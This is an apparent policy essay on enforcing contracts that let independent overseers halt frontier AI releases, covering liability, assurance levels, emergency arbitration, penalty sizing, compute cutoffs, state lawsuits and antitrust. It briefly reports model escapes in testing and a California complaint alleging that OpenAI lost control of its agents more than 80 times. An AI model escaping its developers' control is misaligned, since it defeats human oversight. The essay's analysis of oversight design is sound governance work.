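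The developer should also give up most of its right to sue. If an honest mistake could bring a claim for $420 million, an overseer with a budget of $20 million would not dare to act. Meta's trustees are liable only for bad faith or reckless indifference, proven in court by clear and convincing evidence. That standard seems too generous for someone with power over releases, because it excuses even gross carelessness. The European mandate is a better model. It makes the company indemnify the trustee, except for liabilities that result from wilful default, recklessness, gross negligence or bad faith. An AI contract could also cap what the developer can recover for gross negligence, perhaps at one year's budget. People harmed by a model could still sue the overseer, which is another reason for it to have prepaid insurance.

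### What the overseer owes in return

An overseer should be honest about how much it has been able to check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and look at the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

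No overseer appointed today could promise that a developer had hidden nothing. An overseer that finds 6 escapes in 400 runs can act on them at any level of assurance, but if it finds none, the value of that result depends heavily on who chose the runs and supplied the logs. Whenever the overseer lets a release go ahead, it should state its level of assurance and the assumptions it relied on. Its conclusion should lapse if the developer changes the model enough to undermine those assumptions.

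The contract should also impose these duties:

1. The overseer keeps people on call who can read training logs, judge a cybersecurity test and assess biological risks. It may bring in another organisation for skills it lacks.
2. It lets the developer correct factual errors in its written reasons, but not rewrite the conclusions.
3. It tells the developer within three days if logs are missing or unreadable, so that it can't raise this for the first time on the eve of a release.
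4. It meets agreed security standards, limits secrets to the staff who need them and reports any breach to the developer within 24 hours.
5. It reports to the developer's board every month. Once a year it publishes its spending, its staff changes and the number of holds it called or decided against.
6. It submits to an outside review of its mistakes every year.

The review must look for both unnecessary stops and dangerous releases. The developer will complain about an unnecessary stop, but nobody may notice a dangerous release that happened to cause no harm, so reviewers should re-examine a random sample of the releases that the overseer allowed. In the longer term, Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Many of the group work for organisations that assess or insure AI and would gain customers from the paper's proposals,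 though this proposal would also open their own work to inspection.

### Finding people without ties to developers

Most people with the right expertise work for the companies they would have to oversee, as a commentary in Fortune pointed out in August 2026. The commentary predicts that the FRONTIER Act will make independent verification a profession of its own, but that may take a long time. The European Commission published its first standard mandate for merger trustees in 2003, yet *Remedies in EU Merger Control* notes that only a handful of people and firms offer trustee services.

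Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. Suppose 300 people have the necessary skills, of whom 240 work for developers and another 30 left one within the past two years. A two-year waiting period for everyone would leave 30 candidates. If five developers each need an overseer with eight experts, they need 40 in total. But if the rule covers only the overseer and the deputy, the five developers need only ten people who meet it.

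The contract should therefore set stricter limits on who can decide than on who can advise. A recent employee of the developer could help interpret logs, as long as they disclose the connection and do not advise on models they helped build. The person who decides doesn't have to be a machine-learning researcher. Someone who has investigated air accidents or supervised banks would know how to weigh incomplete evidence under pressure, though they would depend on their advisers to explain it.

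Some of the budget should pay for trainees, because overseers that hired only experienced people would take staff from one another. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation in tiers, which would let junior assessors qualify for narrow tasks first. Former employees who still own shares in the developer are a harder problem, because they may be unable to sell before a stock market listing, and a long halt to a release could cost them more than the overseer will ever pay them. They can advise if they disclose the holding, but they shouldn't decide whether to stop a release.

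## Enforcing the contract when a developer resists

A developer may ignore even a properly appointed overseer. In the invented release, the appeal judge upheld the stop on Monday 8 March, and it runs until 9:00 on Monday 15 March. Suppose the chief executive announces at 9:00 on Tuesday 9 March that customers will get the model on Thursday morning. The board hasn't voted to override the stop, so the release would clearly breach the contract, and the overseer has 48 hours to prevent it.

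### Forty-eight hours to get an order

The overseer first sends the board a written notice of breach that identifies the stop and demands that the developer withdraw the announcement by the evening. It then needs an order from an emergency arbitrator or a judge, whom the developer can't ignore.

An emergency arbitrator handles urgent requests before a full arbitration panel exists, but the usual timetables are too slow for this case. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce tries to appoint one within 24 hours and allows five more days for the decision, which here would be Monday 15 March, the day the stop ends. The International Chamber of Commerce allows 15 days. The contract should name an arbitrator and a substitute who have agreed to be on call, and let them freeze a release within hours. They should decide only whether a stop is in force and whether the developer is about to break it, because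 the appeal judge has already ruled on the six escapes and the developer shouldn't be able to reargue them.

An arbitrator can't fine or jail anyone for disobedience, so the overseer may need a court to back the order. In 2013, for example, a federal judge in New York confirmed an emergency arbitrator's order that Yahoo continue moving its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's system, as their contract required.

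Going to court can be quicker than arbitration. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order on the day of the request and, in urgent cases, before hearing the other side. A federal court's order also binds the developer's officers and anyone who knowingly helps them break it, whereas an arbitrator usually has power only over those who signed the contract. The overseer should have the right to use both courts and arbitration.

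Arbitration is private, which helps because a public account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it. But privacy could also hide the breach. The contract should keep the technical evidence confidential and let the overseer publish that there was a dispute, what the order was and whether the developer obeyed it.

### Standing and irreparable harm

The overseer signed the contract, so it normally has standing (the right to bring a case) in state court or arbitration. Federal courts also require a concrete injury, and losing only the benefit of a promise might not count as one.

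Third parties usually have to persuade an official to act. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups that wanted changes to California's agreement with OpenAI could only write to the attorney general, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025). That role doesn't help when the developer is an ordinary company. An oversight contract could name a second enforcer, such as a research foundation, in case the overseer is too friendly with the developer to sue or can't afford to.

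To get an urgent order, the overseer must also show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't put right later. The developer will argue that releasing the model doesn't harm the overseer itself. The parties should therefore agree in the contract that a release during a stop causes irreparable harm to the public, and that the overseer may rely on that harm. Delaware judges have often accepted such clauses, though they don't have to, and judges elsewhere tend to give them less weight.

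The judge will also consider what the order would cost the developer. At $30 million a day, the four days from Thursday to Monday would cost $120 million. Federal rules call for the applicant, here the overseer, to post security covering the developer's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. That $120 million is six times the overseer's yearly budget, so the developer should agree in advance to a nominal amount. A judge could still ask for more, but would need a reason to depart from the agreed amount.

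Damages are a poor substitute for a court order because the overseer could claim little beyond its unpaid fees, as in a bankruptcy, and money can't undo the release. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, and a court can order it to do so, but attackers may already have used the model to find flaws. If the developer has put the weights online, it can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

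Specific performance is a court order to keep a promise. Judges grant it more readily for a promise not to do something than for a vague duty such as "cooperate fully", because they can more easily tell whether the developer has kept the first kind of promise. "The developer will not release a covered model during a stop" is about as easy to enforce as such a promise can be.

### How large a penalty has to be

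Since an order may come too late, the contract should also make a breach unprofitable. Suppose a developer ignores a stop with 20 days left to run. At $30 million a day, it gains $600 million. If it ends up paying a penalty in 60 percent of such cases, the breach stops being worthwhile, on average, only when

0.6 × penalty > $600 million, so penalty > $1 billion.

If a developer stands to gain $600 million from a breach and is penalized in only 60 percent of cases, an $800 million penalty isn't enough to deter it, because the average cost is only $480 million. Taking away the developer's profit isn't enough either, because it would keep the $600 million in the other 40 percent of cases, for an average gain of $240 million.

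The 60 percent could come from a 90 percent chance that someone detects the breach, an 80 percent chance that the overseer pursues it to the end and an 83 percent chance that a tribunal enforces the penalty. A public release is hard to miss, but internal use of a stopped model is much easier to hide. If the developer pays in only 20 percent of those hidden cases, the penalty has to exceed $3 billion.

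The penalty can be smaller if a court acts quickly. If a judge takes the model offline after five days, the developer gains only $150 million, and a penalty above $250 million is enough. This calculation assumes that managers care about the company's average result, but a chief executive who expects to lose their job unless the model ships may not care about a penalty that arrives two years later.

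| Remedy | How fast it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specific performance | Hours to days | Useless once the weights are public |
| Money in escrow | Days after a ruling | Ties up cash the developer may not have |
| Agreed damages | Months or years | A court may call the sum a penalty |
| Loss of compute | Hours, if the supplier agrees | Fails where the developer owns its data centres |
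| Loss of credit | Weeks | Lenders may prefer the revenue from a release |
| Loss of customers | Weeks or months | Customers may want the model |

If the developer puts money in escrow, a neutral third party holds it until it is due to one side under the contract, so the overseer doesn't have to collect a judgment. But the smaller developer in the earlier example had $4 billion and had promised its lenders to keep $3 billion, so depositing $1 billion would leave it at that minimum on the day of signing. A standby letter of credit, under which a bank pays when the arbitrator certifies a breach, would be easier for the developer to provide. At a hypothetical annual fee of 1 percent, a $1 billion letter would cost $10 million a year.

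The overseer should never receive the money a developer pays for breaching the contract, or it would profit from the breach. A fund for people harmed by AI systems would be a better recipient.

### Why a court may refuse to enforce the sum

American courts generally enforce agreed damages only if the loss was hard to estimate and the sum was a reasonable forecast of it. They refuse to enforce a sum whose purpose is to punish. The $1 billion above is calculated entirely from the developer's gain and the chance of escaping payment, so writing that calculation into the contract would give the developer's lawyers a strong argument that the sum is a penalty.

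Expected harm is a better justification for the same figure. In the earlier example, the model had a 5 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, so the expected harm is also $1 billion. A court might still object that this is the public's loss and not the overseer's, which is another reason to pay the money to a fund for victims.

English law is more permissive about such sums. Since 2015, its courts have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to a party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and an overseer clearly has an interest in having its order to stop obeyed. The parties could choose English law for this clause, although an American court might not apply it.

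The parties could also make a benefit conditional on compliance. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld clauses under which former partners of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald lost deferred payments if they joined a competitor. An investor could hold back part of its funding until the developer had gone a year without breaking a stop. Courts would probably enforce this more readily than a fine. The parties shouldn't describe the $1 billion as the price of releasing early, because managers would then treat a breach as something the company was entitled to buy.

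### Cutting off computing power

The most immediate private sanction would come from the companies that supply computing power. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these suppliers could help enforce AI rules by restricting customers that break them. They compare the suppliers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

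A cloud company can probably tell from its own records whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it has used. But Heim and colleagues say the company can't currently verify whether a customer ran a particular safety test without seeing the customer's code and data. The company therefore couldn't judge a breach itself, so the supply contract should require it to stop serving a named model when the arbitrator certifies one. The cutoff should cover only that model, because cutting off everything the developer runs would hurt hospitals and banks that use its older models.

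The proposal was for legal duties, adopted internationally so that AI work would not move to places with weaker oversight. A private clause leaves a bigger gap because it binds only the suppliers that agree to it. A developer with its own data centres could keep working, and a supplier that has invested in the developer may be reluctant to enforce the clause.

### What public authorities can enforce

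An attorney general can sue without being a party to any oversight contract. The closest arrangement to an oversight contract that a public official can enforce is the memorandum OpenAI signed with California during its 2025 restructuring. The attorney general is a party to it and can take a dispute to court, but it has no clause on damages or penalties. He relied on what OpenAI had told him when he promised not to object to the restructuring, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI broke its word, he could try to reopen the matter, though a judge would probably hesitate to undo the restructuring after investors had relied on it.

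On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It didn't claim a breach of the memorandum. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested models and broke its own internal policies. The office also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

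OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 cases are ones OpenAI itself counted as lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

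The state wants an injunction, repayment of unlawful gains and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The injunction is a more serious threat than the penalties. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Reaching $1 billion would take 200,000 violations by each. A court might count each misled customer as a separate violation, which could produce a very large figure, but a developer planning a breach couldn't know that in advance.

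The suit came four months after the attack, so this route is far too slow to enforce a 14-day stop. A lack of evidence has also hampered it. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. An overseer with direct access to the logs would already have much of the proof, and the contract should let it pass that proof to a public authority.

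Deception claims rest on what a company told the public. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, alleging among other things that the company falsely assured users ChatGPT was safe. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). That case concerns harm to users, but the same kind of claim could apply to a broken oversight promise. If a developer advertises that an outsider can stop its releases and then ignores a stop, the advertisement becomes evidence against it. OpenAI has said publicly that its assessor agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Shutting out those assessors could therefore carry some legal risk, even though the accord is voluntary.

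Under SB 53, a developer's obligations come from both the statute and the developer's own published safety framework, so enforcement can depend on the framework's wording, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, and that this model lacked it. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused the company of refusing to admit that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The watchdog couldn't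 sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

Of these routes, only the memorandum relies on a contract. But a developer can connect its oversight contract to SB 53 by promising in its published framework to obey the overseer's orders to stop. A breach would then expose the developer to a penalty of up to $1 million, which is far less than a $600 million gain, and to an investigation, which might worry it more. The attorney general's office has been preparing for such work. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that the office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

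### Leaving, restructuring and moving the model

A developer that expects to lose in court may try to get out of the contract. A six-month notice requirement prevents it from withdrawing in the middle of a stop, but it could use those months to train a model for release as soon as the notice expires. The contract should therefore continue to cover any model whose training began before then. The overseer should also publish the notice immediately so that customers and lenders can react.

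Another way out is to move the model. Suppose that on 9 March the developer licenses the stopped model to a new subsidiary abroad, and the subsidiary releases it on Thursday. The developer could say that it had released nothing. Three clauses would deal with most of this:

1. The developer promises not to release the model or let anyone else release it.
2. No affiliate, buyer or licensee receives the weights until it has signed the oversight contract.
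3. Transferring the weights counts as a covered action, so the overseer can put it on hold.

These clauses work only if someone catches the transfer in time. A court could order the subsidiary's managers to take the model down if they knew of an earlier order and helped the developer evade it, but enforcing that order abroad might take months. Arbitration has an advantage because more than 170 countries have joined a convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitral awards. It is less clear that the convention covers emergency orders.

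OpenAI's memorandum offers some useful wording for restructurings. While the Foundation holds its special shares, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets or to create new shares that can vote for directors. It also needs that approval to change its founding documents in ways that would harm the Foundation's special rights, including through a merger. An overseer should have a similar veto over any deal that leaves the model with a company the contract doesn't bind.

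The terms on relocation are weaker. When the restructuring went ahead, the California attorney general announced a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). But the memorandum makes this promise subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law, and it requires only 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a move. An oversight contract should fix the court and the arbitrator in advance and require the developer to keep an agent in that jurisdiction to receive legal papers even if the company moves, rather than try to keep the developer in one place.

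### Binding several developers at once

A developer might resist less if its rivals had to stop too, as they would under a contract that takes effect once, say, four of the five leading developers have signed. Signatures should lapse after a year so that a company can't take credit indefinitely for a promise that may never bind it. If the contract ended whenever membership fell to three, any of the four members could free the others by leaving, so the contract should continue to bind the remaining members for at least the six-month notice period.

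The legal danger is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow down together with one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable, and the second is much easier to defend.

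Safety doesn't count for much in either test. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. Their professional society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected that defence. An oversight contract is different because the overseer decides whether to stop a model based on evidence about that model, and doesn't limit the industry's total output. That might persuade a court to use the rule of reason, but no court has considered such a contract.

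Developers that sign separate contracts with the same overseer could still be found to have an illegal agreement with one another. Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers to restrict sales to discount warehouse clubs, each on the understanding that its rivals would do the same, and in 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the manufacturers had illegally agreed among themselves. A clause that makes each developer's signature depend on the others' puts the same kind of understanding in writing. This is another reason for short holds to bind the first developer that signs, whether or not others follow.

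Developers already face a lawsuit of this kind. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies formed an illegal pact on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

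The case looks difficult to win on those facts, because leaders who praise an essay on the same day haven't necessarily agreed to do anything. A signed contract among the same companies would give the plaintiffs proof of an agreement. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a weak claim could discourage a company's lawyers from approving a joint contract. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, which supports the single-developer design.

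Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for one. The accord that Anthropic and OpenAI both signed at the White House later that month includes regular meetings on safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A president's encouragement doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law, though. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability. That would let developers sign together before Congress acts, but only if the president wanted them to.

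### The New York clearing house

Banks in New York once supervised one another by agreement. From 1853 they settled their daily payments through a clearing house. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it, published the findings, and suspended or expelled any bank that failed the examination, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

Expulsion worked because a bank needed the clearing house every day. A bank that lost access had to settle with each of its rivals separately, and its depositors would quickly hear why. No court had to estimate damages or decide who had suffered irreparable harm.

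The arrangement had much less power over firms that could do without it. In 1903 the clearing house demanded larger cash reserves from trust companies, which did much the same business as banks, and most of them gave up its services rather than comply. Four years later, the worst runs of the Panic of 1907 were on trust companies. Strict terms had driven out the firms that most needed supervision, and a strict AI contract could easily do the same.

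An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body today would lose little except some reputation. Expulsion would be a serious penalty only if membership provided something a developer constantly needs, such as cheaper computing power or the right to sell to government. The overseer should decide on expulsion without the other members, because they compete with the developer and might welcome its expulsion.

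### Giving the contract a statute behind it

Several proposals would write the missing penalty into law. One would copy FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google and Demis Hassabis have backed versions of this idea for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another version. Thomas, who has promoted the idea since April 2026, admits that enforcement is the least developed part of the proposals.

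His own version fills some of that gap. Every frontier developer would have to follow the body's rules, starting with those whose models took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. Officials could add a company that had plainly arranged its business to stay outside the limit. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for internal use. The body's staff would examine developers and try to settle disputes by getting problems fixed. If that failed, a developer could appeal a formal decision to the body's board, then to a government supervisor, and finally to a federal court. The supervisor would handle the worst violations and could impose large fines or suspend a model already in use.

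Unlike a private contract, a statute doesn't require anyone to prove irreparable harm or defend an agreed penalty, and developers gain nothing by withdrawing. It could also exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering foreign models that the body hadn't cleared, although he accepts that determined individuals would still get access.

Developers could come to control the body, so Thomas proposes a board on which independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. The supervisor could veto new members, but only the board could remove sitting ones, which matters because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He would fund the body through a charge on computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. These protections are sensible, but the three appeal stages he describes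 could take months, so the body would still need something like a 72-hour hold to keep a disputed model off the market in the meantime.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) prefers several private regulators that the government would license and oversee. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that met their regulator's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants the regulators to compete so that they try different methods, with safeguards against a race to the laxest regulator. He would regulate the company as a whole because models change almost weekly. Regulating the company would also make it harder for a developer to escape oversight by splitting or renaming a model.

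The sanction here is losing the protection from lawsuits. The overseer spends nothing to enforce it, and because the protection is a benefit created by law, the rule against contractual penalties wouldn't block it. But the sanction's strength depends on how much the developer fears being sued. If a breach gains $600 million and leads to expulsion 60 percent of the time, the protection has to be worth more than $1 billion to the developer to deter the breach. A young company with few customers, or one that expects to win such lawsuits anyway, may value it at far less.
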